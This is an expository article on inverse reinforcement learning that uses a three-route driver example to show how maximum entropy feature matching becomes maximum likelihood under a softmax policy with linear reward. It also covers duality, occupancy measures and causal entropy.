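# Maximum entropy feature matching and maximum likelihood in inverse reinforcement learning: how one problem becomes the other

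## Demonstrations, feature counts and the unknown reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, which is a number for each action an agent can take in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behavior that collects as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody can write the reward down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays clear of pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed and avoids needless lane changes, and a reward would have to state exactly how to weigh these goals against each other. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but doubted that they could state those weights, so they proposed inferring the reward from demonstrations.

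*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the drawback of copying a demonstrator's actions with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A copied rule such as "turn right at this intersection" is no help at an intersection the demonstrator never reached, but a learned preference for roads with higher speed limits still applies there. Learning preferences also works at scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), describes a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

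Maximum entropy feature matching and maximum likelihood are two ways to infer a reward from demonstrations, and under certain conditions they are the same problem. Feature matching looks for the most random behavior whose average feature counts match the demonstrator's, and it is stated without a reward. Maximum likelihood assumes an agent who usually, but not always, picks the better option, and chooses the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable.

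### A driver with three routes

A driver makes the same trip repeatedly. At the start she can turn left and go directly to her destination by side streets (route A, no main-road miles). Or she can turn right, reach a junction and choose between route B, with one mile of main road, and route C, with two. An observer records seven trips: two on A, none on B and five on C.

A Markov decision process, or decision process for short, describes such a situation by its states, its actions, its transition probabilities and a horizon, the maximum number of moves. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. The driver's states are the start, the junction and the destination. Her actions are left and right at the start, and B and C at the junction. Each action leads to one next state with certainty, and the horizon is two moves. Textbook definitions also include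 a reward, which is unknown in the inverse problem.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. This driver's policy is determined by p, the probability of turning right at the start, and q, the probability of choosing C at the junction. Route A has probability 1 − p, route B has p(1 − q) and route C has pq. A trajectory is one run of states and actions from start to end, so each of the seven trips is a trajectory.

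A feature is a measurable quantity that the reward may depend on. The only feature in this example is main-road miles, counted on the last move of the trip as 0 for the left turn, 1 for B and 2 for C. The feature count of a trajectory is the sum of the feature along it, and the feature expectation of a policy is the average feature count over the trajectories the policy produces. The driver's policy has feature expectation p(1 − q) × 1 + pq × 2 = p(1 + q). The average in the record is (2 × 0 + 5 × 2)/7 = 10/7 miles.

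A linear reward is a weighted sum of features, and its weights, one for each feature, are written θ (theta). If the only feature is main-road miles, θ = −1/2 means that the driver loses half a unit of reward per mile. Real applications use more features, but the algebra is the same.

### Equal feature counts, equal reward

Abbeel and Ng's central observation fits on one line. Write φ for the vector of features and let the sum run over the moves of a trajectory. Because the weights are constants, they come out of the average:

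E[Σ θ·φ] = θ·E[Σ φ].

The left side is the expected reward of a policy, and the right side is the weights times its feature expectation. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore earn equal expected reward, and they do so for every θ. An imitator who matches the demonstrator's feature expectations does as well as the demonstrator without ever learning what the demonstrator wanted. (Abbeel and Ng let the horizon run forever and discount later rewards. On a short trip no discounting is necessary, and the step is identical.)

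For example, one policy copies the record, taking A with probability 2/7 and C with probability 5/7, for a mean of 10/7 miles. Another always turns right, then takes B with probability 4/7 and C with probability 3/7, for a mean of 4/7 + 6/7 = 10/7 miles. If the driver's weight is −1/2, the first policy earns 2/7 × 0 + 5/7 × (−1) = −5/7 on average, and the second earns 4/7 × (−1/2) + 3/7 × (−1) = −5/7. If the weight is +3, both earn 30/7.

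The match need not be exact for the expected rewards to be close. If the two feature expectations lie within a distance ε of each other and the weight vector has length at most 1, the expected rewards differ by at most ε, because the inner product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) add in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that matching is necessary as well as sufficient for equal reward. If the feature expectations differ by a vector d and the demonstrator's weights are also d, the expected rewards differ by the squared length of d. An imitator who does not know the weights can rule out such a gap only by matching.

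The guarantee depends on which features are included. Suppose route B has a toll booth and the driver loses one unit of reward whenever she takes it. The copying policy now loses nothing to the toll and the always-right policy loses 4/7, though their mean mileage is still the same. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward departs from a linear one by a small error in each state, the imitator's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest such error. Adding a toll feature would remove the problem, but someone has to think of including it.

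### What matching leaves open

Feature matching yields a policy but does not determine the reward, because many rewards explain the same behavior. A driver who always took route C would act optimally under any positive weight on main-road miles. The same driver would also act optimally under a weight of zero, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

The seven recorded trips are harder to explain. With a positive weight, the best policy is always to take C, and with a negative weight, it is always to take A. A driver who sometimes takes A and sometimes C can be perfectly optimal only if θ = 0, which makes the reward the same for every route and therefore uninformative. Human data usually has this problem, because people make mistakes and the model omits things they care about.

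Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that changing the scale of a reward never changes the optimal policy, but that other changes do, perhaps only in states that no demonstration visited. If each route had its own weight and the driver had only ever taken A, she would never have reached the junction, and we could not learn from her record whether she prefers B to C. That would matter if roadworks closed the left turn. Economists in dynamic discrete choice, a field that estimates preferences from sequences of choices, call this the identification problem, and Rawat and Rust treat it as a foundational challenge for both fields.

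The feature expectation does not determine the policy either, since many policies can have the same one. In the example, a policy that takes route A with probability a, B with probability 4/7 − 2a and C with probability 3/7 + a matches the feature expectation for any a from 0 to 2/7.

The mixture an imitator ends up with can depend on where the search starts. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy. It then finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes an optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It repeats this until the margin falls below a tolerance. Before each trip, the imitator picks one policy from the collection at random, with fixed probabilities. If the search starts from "always A", the next policy is "always C", and the mixture that matches 10/7 is 2/7 A and 5/7 C. If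 it starts from "always B", the next policy is again "always C", but the matching mixture is 4/7 B and 3/7 C. Both mixtures match exactly, but only one of them ever uses the side streets. Ziebart and colleagues objected that the method had no rule for choosing between such answers.

### The most random policy that matches

Their own rule was to choose the most random distribution over trajectories among those that match the feature counts. They measured randomness by entropy, which for outcomes with probabilities P is −Σ P log P, the average of minus the log probability. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The entropies of three matching policies for the driver, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

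| Policy | Route A | Route B | Route C | Mean miles | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the record | 2/7 | 0 | 5/7 | 10/7 | 0.60 |
| Always turn right | 0 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 10/7 | 0.68 |
| Most random match | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 10/7 | 0.96 |

The policy in the bottom row has the highest entropy of all the matching policies. Its probabilities double with each extra mile, which is an example of the exponential form that maximum entropy solutions take.

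The argument for this choice is that any other matching policy adds a preference between routes that the constraint does not support. The physicist Edwin Jaynes made the general case in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), where he described the maximum entropy estimate as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". The modeler decides what counts as information, though. The bottom row gives route B a probability of 2/7, although the driver never took it, because her mean mileage was the only information used.

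For decisions in sequence, the right quantity to maximize is causal entropy, the expected sum, over time steps, of the entropy of the action given what the agent knows at that step. The most random match turns right with probability 6/7 (entropy 0.41) and takes C at the junction with probability 2/3 (entropy 0.64). The driver reaches the junction with probability only 6/7, so the causal entropy is 0.41 + 6/7 × 0.64, or 0.96. This equals the entropy over routes because nothing in her world happens by chance. In a world with chance, the entropy of whole trajectories also includes the randomness of the surroundings, while causal entropy includes only the randomness of the agent's own choices. Gleave and Toyer warn that maximizing trajectory entropy there would favor actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

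The step from this rule to maximum likelihood uses relative entropy, also called KL divergence, which measures how far a distribution P is from another distribution Q. It equals Σ P log(P/Q) and is zero only when P and Q are equal. If Q gives each of the three routes probability 1/3, the relative entropy is log 3 minus the entropy of P. So among the policies that match the feature counts, the one with the highest entropy is also the closest to Q.

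The likelihood of a model is the probability it assigns to the recorded data, as a function of the model's parameters. For the seven trips, it is P(A)² × P(C)⁵. With no restriction on the policy, the likelihood is highest when the policy matches the observed frequencies, P(A) = 2/7 and P(C) = 5/7. Maximum likelihood becomes informative only when the candidate policies are limited, for instance to those of agents with a linear reward.

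A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and concave if the line never passes above it. Any local minimum of a convex function is its lowest value. Entropy is a concave function of the route probabilities. In the example, entropy rises as a goes from 0 to 1/7, then falls as a goes from 1/7 to 2/7.

We can use a Lagrange multiplier θ to replace the constraint that the mean mileage equal 10/7. We add θ times the expected mileage above 10/7 to the objective, then adjust θ, which may be negative, until the best policy has a mean of 10/7. The added term gives the policy a reward of θ per main-road mile, so a problem that began without a reward now has a linear one. Gleave and Toyer also interpret the multipliers as the weights of a reward function.

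### The equivalence and where it came from

The policy that maximizes causal entropy while matching the demonstrator's feature expectations is that of a softmax agent with a linear reward. Such an agent picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of that action's long-run value. The weights in its reward are the Lagrange multipliers of the matching constraints. Of all possible weights, these also give the demonstrated actions the highest likelihood under the corresponding softmax policy. This equivalence holds without qualification for the driver, but it needs care when transitions are random, because the average feature counts of a few recorded trips then depend on chance as well as on the demonstrator's choices.

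Jaynes showed in 1957 that the usual computational rules of statistical mechanics follow from maximum entropy, if one treats the subject as inference from partial knowledge instead of as a physical theory. The 2008 paper applied the principle to inverse reinforcement learning and gave an exact treatment for deterministic worlds, in which every action has one certain result. For random transitions, it gave an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behavior.

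Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS data they collected from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. They modeled the road network as a deterministic decision process with more than 300,000 road segments. There was little randomness to model, because a driver who turns onto a street almost always ends up on it. They described each path by 22 feature counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On trips not used for fitting, the predicted routes shared 78.8 percent of their distance with the drivers' actual routes, compared with 72.4 percent for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

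*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) addresses sequential decisions under uncertainty. It replaces the entropy of whole paths with causal entropy and derives the softmax policy as the exact solution.

Economists had derived the same softmax formula from different assumptions. In the models that John Rust introduced in 1987, people always choose the best option, but the observer cannot see part of what each option is worth to them, so their choices look random. Rawat and Rust show that the two accounts lead to the same choice probabilities. In the economic models, the randomness comes from the observer's missing information, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning the agent behaves as if it valued randomness for its own sake. Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason for that assumption.

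## From matched averages to likelihood in a single choice of route

The driver's world is deterministic, so her policy and her route probabilities carry the same information. The probability of turning right is P(B) + P(C), and the probability of choosing C at the junction is P(C) divided by that sum. We can therefore treat the trip as a single choice among three routes.

Write f(r) for the feature count of route r and m for the demonstrated mean, which is 10/7 miles in the example. We want the probabilities P(r) that

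maximize −Σ P(r) log P(r)

subject to Σ P(r) f(r) = m and Σ P(r) = 1,

where every sum runs over the routes.

### The exponential form

Give each constraint a multiplier and add it to the entropy:

L(P, θ, λ) = −Σ P(r) log P(r) + θ (Σ P(r) f(r) − m) + λ (Σ P(r) − 1).

This function is the Lagrangian. If we hold θ and λ fixed and vary the probability of one route, the derivative of L is −log P(r) − 1 + θ f(r) + λ. It is zero when

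P(r) = exp(θ f(r)) × exp(λ − 1).

The factor exp(λ − 1) is the same for every route, so all it does is scale the probabilities until they sum to 1. We can write it as 1/Z(θ), which gives

P_θ(r) = exp(θ f(r)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ f(r)).

Physicists call the normalizing sum Z the partition function. L is concave in the probabilities, so the point where its derivatives vanish is a maximum. No probability is negative, because exponentials are positive. With several features, θ and f(r) become vectors and θ f(r) becomes their inner product, but the steps stay the same.

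The product θ f(r) is the total reward of route r under a linear reward with weight θ, so a route's probability depends only on its reward. Maximizing entropy with fixed feature expectations gives this exponential form. Conversely, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that every distribution of this form has the highest entropy among all distributions with the same feature expectations. For example, the normal distribution has the highest entropy among distributions with the same mean and variance.

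We still need θ for the driver. Let x stand for exp(θ). Routes A, B and C then have probabilities proportional to 1, x and x², and the matching constraint is

(x + 2x²) / (1 + x + x²) = 10/7.

Multiplying out gives 4x² − 3x − 10 = 0, whose roots are 2 and −5/4. An exponential cannot be negative, so x = 2 and θ = ln 2, or about 0.69. The partition function is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, and the route probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. These are the same probabilities as the "most random match" in the earlier table.

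### The dual loss is a likelihood

With three routes we could solve the constraint by hand. Larger problems usually have no explicit solution, and the standard approach is to turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one in θ. To do this we substitute the exponential form back into the Lagrangian. Since log P_θ(r) = θ f(r) − log Z(θ), the entropy of P_θ is log Z(θ) minus θ times the model's mean feature count. The Lagrangian adds θ times that same mean and subtracts θ m. The two terms with the model's mean cancel, leaving

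g(θ) = log Z(θ) − θ m.

This is the dual loss. For a given θ, g(θ) is the largest value the Lagrangian can take over all distributions. If a distribution matches the mean, both added terms are zero, so its Lagrangian equals its entropy. Therefore, no matching distribution can have entropy above g(θ), for any θ. We minimize g(θ) over θ because the lowest upper bound is the most informative.

| θ | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Mean miles | Dual loss g(θ) |
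|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln 2 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0.57 | 1.550 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.099 |
| ln 2 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 1.43 | 0.956 |
| ln 3 | 1/13 | 3/13 | 9/13 | 1.62 | 0.996 |

At θ = ln 2 the bound is ln 7 − (10/7) ln 2, about 0.956, and the fitted distribution has exactly that entropy. The constrained problem and its dual therefore have the same optimal value, which is called strong duality. The slope of g is the model's mean minus the demonstrated mean. It is negative in the first two rows, zero in the third and positive in the last, so g is lowest where the two means match.

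Now take the seven recorded trips and ask how probable they are under P_θ. The average negative log-likelihood is minus the mean of log P_θ over the trips. Each trip contributes log Z(θ) − θ f(r), and averaging over the trips replaces f(r) with the demonstrated mean:

average negative log-likelihood = log Z(θ) − θ m.

This expression equals g(θ) at every θ, so any method that lowers one lowers the other by the same amount. As a check, the fitted model gives the seven trips a probability of (1/7)² × (4/7)⁵, or about 0.0012. Dividing its negative logarithm by seven gives ln 7 − (10/7) ln 2, the same 0.956 as before.

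Berger, Della Pietra and Della Pietra (1996), in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Natural Language Processing*, present this as two searches, one for the highest entropy among distributions that satisfy the constraints and the other for the highest likelihood among all real-valued weights. Their printed dual function is the log-likelihood, so they maximize it. It has the opposite sign from the function that substitution gives.

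They regard the result as an added justification. A reader who finds maximum entropy unconvincing can still accept the fitted model, because it best accounts for the data among models of the same exponential form. But the restriction to exponential models came from maximizing entropy, so a reader who rejects that step needs another reason for the restriction, such as the assumption that the driver chooses by softmax.

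Sometimes no finite weight minimizes the loss. Suppose all seven trips had used route C, for a mean of 2 miles. Only the distribution that always picks C matches that mean, so it is the maximum entropy solution, with entropy zero. But P_θ gives every route a positive probability at any finite θ. At θ = ln 10, C has a probability of 100/111 and the loss is about 0.10, and the loss keeps falling toward zero as θ grows. Berger and colleagues note in a footnote that the maximum entropy model in this case is a limit of exponential models.

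### Optimality without calculus

The Lagrangian argument relies on derivatives and general theorems about constrained optimization. A shorter proof uses neither, and it also shows how much less entropy any other matching distribution has.

Let P* be the fitted distribution and P any other distribution with the same mean feature count. The relative entropy from P to P* is Σ P log P − Σ P log P*. The first sum is minus the entropy of P. In the second, log P*(r) equals θ f(r) − log Z, so its average depends only on the mean feature count. P and P* have the same mean, which lets us average over P* instead of P without changing the result, and the average of log P* over P* is minus the entropy of P*. Putting the two together,

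relative entropy from P to P* = entropy of P* − entropy of P.

Relative entropy is never negative, because log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = P*/P and averaging over P shows that the average of log(P*/P) is at most zero, and relative entropy is minus that average. So P* has more entropy than every other matching distribution.

For the driver, the policy that copies the record has entropy 0.5983, and its relative entropy to the fitted distribution is (2/7) ln 2 + (5/7) ln(5/4) = 0.3574. The policy that always turns right has entropy 0.6829 and relative entropy 0.2728. For each policy, the entropy and relative entropy add up to 0.9557.

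The same substitution settles the likelihood side. Let Q be any exponential distribution built on the same features, with whatever weight. The average of log(P*/Q) also depends only on the mean feature count, so for every matching P

relative entropy from P to Q = relative entropy from P to P* + relative entropy from P* to Q.

Della Pietra, Della Pietra and Lafferty (1995), in *Inducing Features of Random Fields*, compare this to the Pythagorean theorem, with P, P* and Q as the corners of a right triangle and relative entropy in the role of squared length. When P is the observed route frequencies, minimizing the relative entropy from P to Q is the same as maximizing the likelihood of the trips under Q, and the identity shows that the minimum is at Q = P*. If Q gives each route probability 1/3, the identity becomes 0.5003 = 0.3574 + 0.1429. The last term is the difference between the equal-probability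 model's loss, 1.0986, and the best loss.

Della Pietra and colleagues also deal with the driver who always takes C. The exponential family might contain no distribution that matches the feature expectations, so they add all the limits of its members and show that exactly one distribution in the enlarged family does.

Maximum entropy and maximum likelihood give the same distribution even though relative entropy is not symmetric. Osa and colleagues illustrate the asymmetry with two ways of approximating a distribution that has two peaks. If the approximation is the first argument, it concentrates on one peak, and if it is the second, it spreads over both. The two problems can still agree because they start from different distributions. Maximum entropy starts from equal probabilities and finds the closest distribution that matches the mean, while maximum likelihood starts from the observed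 frequencies and finds the closest exponential distribution. Both arrive at the only exponential distribution that matches the mean.

### A fit to the mean, not to the routes

In seven trips, the fitted model expects one on A, two on B and four on C. The driver made two, none and five. Both add up to ten miles, and the fit used only that total. The likelihood of the seven trips is exp(10θ)/Z(θ)⁷, which depends on their total mileage but not on how they were split among the routes. A record of four trips on B and three on C would give the same θ and the same minimum loss. This is also why the minimum loss, 0.956, is above 0.598, the entropy of the observed frequencies and the lowest loss any distribution could reach. No value of θ can remove the difference.

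A summary is sufficient if it keeps all the information in the data about the parameter. Total mileage is sufficient for θ here, and it remains a single number however many trips the observer records. According to *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (2025), statisticians originally discovered exponential families as the distributions whose sufficient statistics do not grow in dimension with the amount of data.

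One defense of discarding the split is a counting argument. Suppose the driver picked each of her seven trips at random, with equal probabilities, and we kept only the sequences that total ten miles. There are 161 of them. In 105, she takes A once, B twice and C four times, which are the fitted proportions. In 35, she takes B four times and C three times, and in 21 she makes the split in the record. The statistician Cosma Shalizi generalizes this argument in his notes *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006). If we draw very large samples from a uniform distribution and keep only those with given averages, their frequencies almost certainly lie close to the maximum entropy distribution.

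Shalizi accepts maximum entropy only as a shortcut for such probability calculations and rejects it as a general rule of inference. He objects that nothing in logic or probability theory requires a model's expected values to equal the observed averages. In many familiar distributions the mean is close to the most probable value, which makes matching the averages look reasonable, but a distribution with two peaks may have its mean between them, where outcomes are very rare. The driver's record has two peaks, since she drives either no main-road miles or two.

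He also points out that a physicist studying a gas can measure only a few totals, whereas a data analyst has every observation and chooses to reduce them to averages. If the analyst constrains the full set of observed frequencies, maximum entropy returns those frequencies. In the example, adding a second feature that equals 1 on route B and 0 elsewhere would have this effect. The only distribution that matched both averages would be the observed frequencies, and the weight on the new feature would go to minus infinity. The choice of features therefore determines how much of the record the model has to match. Della Pietra and colleagues make a similar point about larger problems, noting that a model with one more feature than training examples can fit those examples almost perfectly and still be useless for predicting new cases.

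The list of routes matters too, because entropy treats every route on it alike. Suppose two parallel one-mile roads replace route B. The partition function becomes 1 + 2x + x², which is (1 + x)², and the mean is 2x/(1 + x). Setting this to 10/7 gives x = 5/2, so θ rises from 0.69 to 0.92. The inferred reward per mile is about a third larger, even though the driver's seven trips are the same.

To avoid this, a modeler can choose a reference distribution q over routes and minimize the relative entropy from P to q instead of maximizing entropy. The same steps then give P(r) proportional to q(r) exp(θ f(r)). Giving each of the two parallel roads half of route B's reference probability brings θ back to ln 2. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) use this version for trajectories in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and take q from the transition probabilities of the decision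 process. When every action has only one possible result, their q weights all trajectories equally, and the problem reduces to maximizing entropy.

### From gases to spelling to taxi routes

The mathematics is much older than inverse reinforcement learning. *From Physics to Statistics* (2026) dates the first ideas behind exponential families to the development of statistical mechanics between 1870 and 1900. Ludwig Boltzmann worked with sets of molecular states whose total energy was fixed. By Shalizi's account, J. Willard Gibbs made the calculations easier by fixing the expected total instead and maximizing entropy. The driver's 161 sequences correspond to Boltzmann's version. If all 161 are equally likely, a trip uses A, B and C with probabilities of 13, 31 and 56 percent, close to the 14, 29 and 57 percent that follow from fixing only the mean.

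In the 1930s, Ronald Fisher and then Georges Darmois, Bernard Koopman and Edwin Pitman reached the same family of distributions by studying sufficiency. According to Holmes in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Jaynes's 1957 argument began when he discovered Claude Shannon's work on communication as a graduate student. Shannon had derived the entropy formula without reference to heat or molecules, and Jaynes concluded that the same logic lay behind its use in both communication and thermodynamics.

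By the 1990s, computers were fast enough to fit such models to text. Berger and colleagues modeled how an expert translator renders the English word "in" in French. If we know only that the translator always uses one of five phrases, maximum entropy gives each a probability of 1/5. Each further fact about the translator's habits becomes a constraint with its own weight. *A maximum entropy approach to adaptive statistical language modelling* (Rosenfeld, 1996) used pairs of words in which the first affects the chance of seeing the second much later in a document, so that the model could adapt to the topic. Della Pietra and colleagues modeled English spelling. Their first feature counted lowercase letters and received a weight of about 1.944, which makes a string with a lowercase letter in a given position about seven times as probable as the same string with another kind of character there.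 Similarly, the driver's weight of ln 2 means that one more mile makes a route twice as probable.

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues modeled paths through a decision process the way the language models had modeled phrases or strings. They cite Jaynes for the result that maximizing entropy under feature constraints also maximizes the likelihood of the data. Their taxi trips had many different origins and destinations, so each trip needed its own list of possible paths and its own partition function, while all trips shared one set of weights. The dual loss therefore contains the average of log Z over the trips, much as the translation model has a separate Z for each English sentence. The fitted model matches the feature counts averaged over all trips, but not necessarily those of any single trip.

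The 2008 paper also explains why the model should normalize over whole paths. Some earlier methods chose each action by a softmax over the value of behaving optimally afterwards. Set θ = 0 in the driver's world, so that all routes are equally good. Such a method gives left and right probability 1/2 each, and then splits the right turn into 1/4 for B and 1/4 for C. The path model gives each route 1/3. In general, the step-by-step method penalizes routes that share their early moves with many others, even when their rewards are the same. (A softmax policy whose action values include future entropy avoids the problem and, in a world without chance, reproduces the path probabilities exactly.)

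On the Pittsburgh data, the path model's routes overlapped with the drivers' actual routes by 78.8 percent and the step-by-step model's by 77.3 percent, but their likelihoods differed more. The average log probability of a recorded route was −6.85 under the path model and −7.91 under the step-by-step model, so the path model made a typical route nearly three times as probable. For random transitions, the paper's approximation multiplies the exponential by the transition probabilities, although an agent chooses only its actions and not their outcomes.

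Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, minimize the same loss, log Z minus the average reward of the demonstrations, to infer what attracts visitors to the exhibits in a museum gallery. Their reward depends on the distance between a feature vector and a learned point in curved space, instead of being a weighted sum of features. The loss is still a negative log-likelihood, but it is guaranteed to be convex only when the reward is linear in the weights. At a minimum of the loss, the model and the demonstrations agree on the average gradient of the reward with respect to its parameters, which is the feature count only when the reward is linear.

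## From matched feature counts to the softmax policy in sequential decisions

When every action has only one possible result, choosing a policy amounts to choosing route probabilities, but this is no longer true when results are random. For example, if roadworks close route C on half of all days and the driver finds out only at the junction, she can choose how often to turn right and which open route to take, but not how often C is open. The maximization must therefore be over her action probabilities, with the transition probabilities held fixed.

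Write π_t(a | s) for the probability that a policy takes action a in state s on move t, φ(s, a) for the features of that move, and m for the demonstrated feature expectation. In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues pose the problem as

maximize H(π) = E_π[−Σ log π_t(a_t | s_t)]

subject to E_π[Σ φ(s_t, a_t)] = m,

where the sums run over the moves of a trajectory and E_π is the average over the trajectories that π produces. The action probabilities in each state must also sum to 1. H(π) is the causal entropy.

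### Why the policy's own probabilities are awkward variables

A maximization problem is convex if its objective is concave and its constraints allow a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Any local maximum of such a problem is also a global one. Gleave and Toyer point out that the problem above is not convex in general, and the driver's case is an example. Her feature expectation is p(1 + q), so the matching policies lie on the curve p(1 + q) = 10/7. The policy that copies the record has p = 5/7 and q = 1, and the policy that always turns right has p = 1 and q = 3/7. The policy halfway between them, at p = 6/7 and q = 5/7, has a mean of 72/49, or about 1.47 miles, which does not match, so the set of matching policies is not convex.

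The curve arises because what the driver does at the junction matters only on trips that reach it, so q always appears multiplied by p. Longer problems contain longer products. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024), which studies large populations of interacting agents, has the same problem and attributes it to a constraint that is non-convex in the policy. Following 2018 work by Zhou and colleagues, it removes the problem by changing variables.

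### Occupancy measures

The new variables are the probabilities of each state and action together. The occupancy measure μ_t(s, a) is the probability that the policy is in state s on move t and takes action a there. The driver has four such numbers, which are 1 − p for left, p for right, p(1 − q) for B and pq for C. If we treat them as unknowns and call them l, r, b and c, her policy must satisfy

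l + r = 1, b + c = r, and b + 2c = 10/7,

with no number below zero. The first equation puts her at the start on every trip. The second makes the trips that leave the junction equal the trips that reach it, and the third matches the mileage. All three are linear.

In general, the probability of starting in s must equal Σ_a μ_1(s, a), and for every later move

Σ_a μ_{t+1}(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) μ_t(s, a),

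where P(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability. These are the flow constraints. The feature expectation is the sum of μ_t(s, a) φ(s, a) over all moves, states and actions, so matching is linear as well, with or without chance in the transitions.

To recover the policy, we divide each occupancy by the total for its state:

π_t(a | s) = μ_t(s, a) / Σ_a′ μ_t(s, a′).

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe this as a one-to-one correspondence between policies and occupancy measures. That is true if the policy visits every state. If the driver always turned left, every value of q would give the same occupancy measure. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give all actions in an unvisited state equal probability and call that choice arbitrary. The choice has no effect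 on the problem, because an unvisited state adds nothing to the entropy or the feature counts.

Averaging two occupancy measures corresponds to the driver flipping a fair coin before each trip to decide which of two policies to follow. If one policy copies the record and the other always turns right, the averaged occupancies are 1/7 for left, 6/7 for right, 2/7 for B and 4/7 for C. The mean is still 10/7 miles. The single policy with these occupancies has q = (4/7)/(6/7) = 2/3, whereas averaging the two values of q gave 5/7. In this example, the average also happens to be the most random match.

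### Causal entropy is concave in the occupancies

The flow and matching constraints are linear, so they define a convex set. The problem is convex if causal entropy is a concave function of the occupancy measure. A short proof of this concavity uses a coin flip to choose between two policies.

Follow policy π with probability w and policy π′ with probability 1 − w. In any state, the resulting action probabilities are a weighted average of those of π and π′, with weights proportional to how often each policy brings the agent there. The entropy of a single choice is concave, so the entropy of the averaged probabilities is at least the weighted average of the two entropies. Multiplying by the probability of being in the state, then summing over states and moves, gives

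H(mixture) ≥ w H(π) + (1 − w) H(π′).

Equality requires the two policies to agree in every state that both visit. Both begin from the same starting states, so if they agree there, they reach the same states on the second move with the same probabilities, and so on to the end, which gives them the same occupancy measure. The inequality is therefore strict whenever the occupancy measures differ. In the driver's case, the halfway occupancy measure has entropy 0.956, above the average of 0.641 for the two policies it mixes.

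Ho and Ermon reach the same conclusion through the log-sum inequality. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend it beyond entropy. They show that any strictly concave bonus for random action choices is also strictly concave in the occupancy measure, although an earlier paper had suggested that this could fail. Strict concavity leaves only one maximizer, whereas without an entropy term all of the driver's policies that match the feature counts would tie.

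The 2010 paper states that the problem is convex, which seems to contradict Gleave and Toyer only because the two papers use different variables. Ziebart and colleagues treat the product of all the action probabilities along each sequence of states and actions as one unknown. For the driver, these products are the three route probabilities. The matching constraint is linear in them, but their number grows exponentially with the horizon. A problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 moves has about 10³² such sequences, but only 800 occupancies.

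The products also fail when the horizon is infinite, because they then contain infinitely many factors below 1. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* gives this as the reason for returning to policies and occupancies in that case. Each visit is then multiplied by a discount factor, a number below 1, once for every move that has passed. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) drops discounting and uses long-run frequencies as occupancies, which requires the extra assumption that those frequencies settle down under every policy. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the name "hidden convexity" for problems that become convex after an invertible change of variables.

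### When the dual problem has the same optimal value

The driver's constrained problem and its dual had the same optimal value, but this strong duality depends on certain conditions. Ziebart and colleagues rely on it to show that the solution has a softmax form. To justify it, they use a version of Slater's condition from convex optimization, which requires a point that satisfies all the constraints without lying on the edge of the allowed set. Here the edge consists of the policies that give some available action a probability of zero. Ziebart and colleagues therefore state two requirements.

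- Some policy must be able to achieve the prescribed feature counts.
- The distribution must have full support, so that every possible action has a positive probability.

Any mean strictly between 0 and 2 miles meets both requirements in the driver's world. A mean of exactly 2 is achievable only by always taking C, so the policy lacks full support. The primal and dual optimal values still agree, but no finite weight reaches the dual minimum, as with the record of seven trips on C. A mean of 2.1 miles fails the first requirement, and the dual loss falls without limit. When transitions are random, the average over a few recorded trips can be unachievable by chance. This cannot happen if the demonstrated average is itself an expectation under the true transition probabilities.

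The 2010 paper assumes full support "for technical simplicity" and notes that allowing a small deviation in each constraint would make the assumption unnecessary.

Ho and Ermon consider the most demanding version of the problem, in which the policy must match the expert's occupancy of every state and action. The multipliers then form a table with one cost for each state and action. Ho and Ermon show that if an optimal table exists, the soft-optimal policy under it reproduces the expert's occupancy measure exactly. No optimal table exists in the driver example, because the driver never took B and no finite cost makes the probability of B zero.

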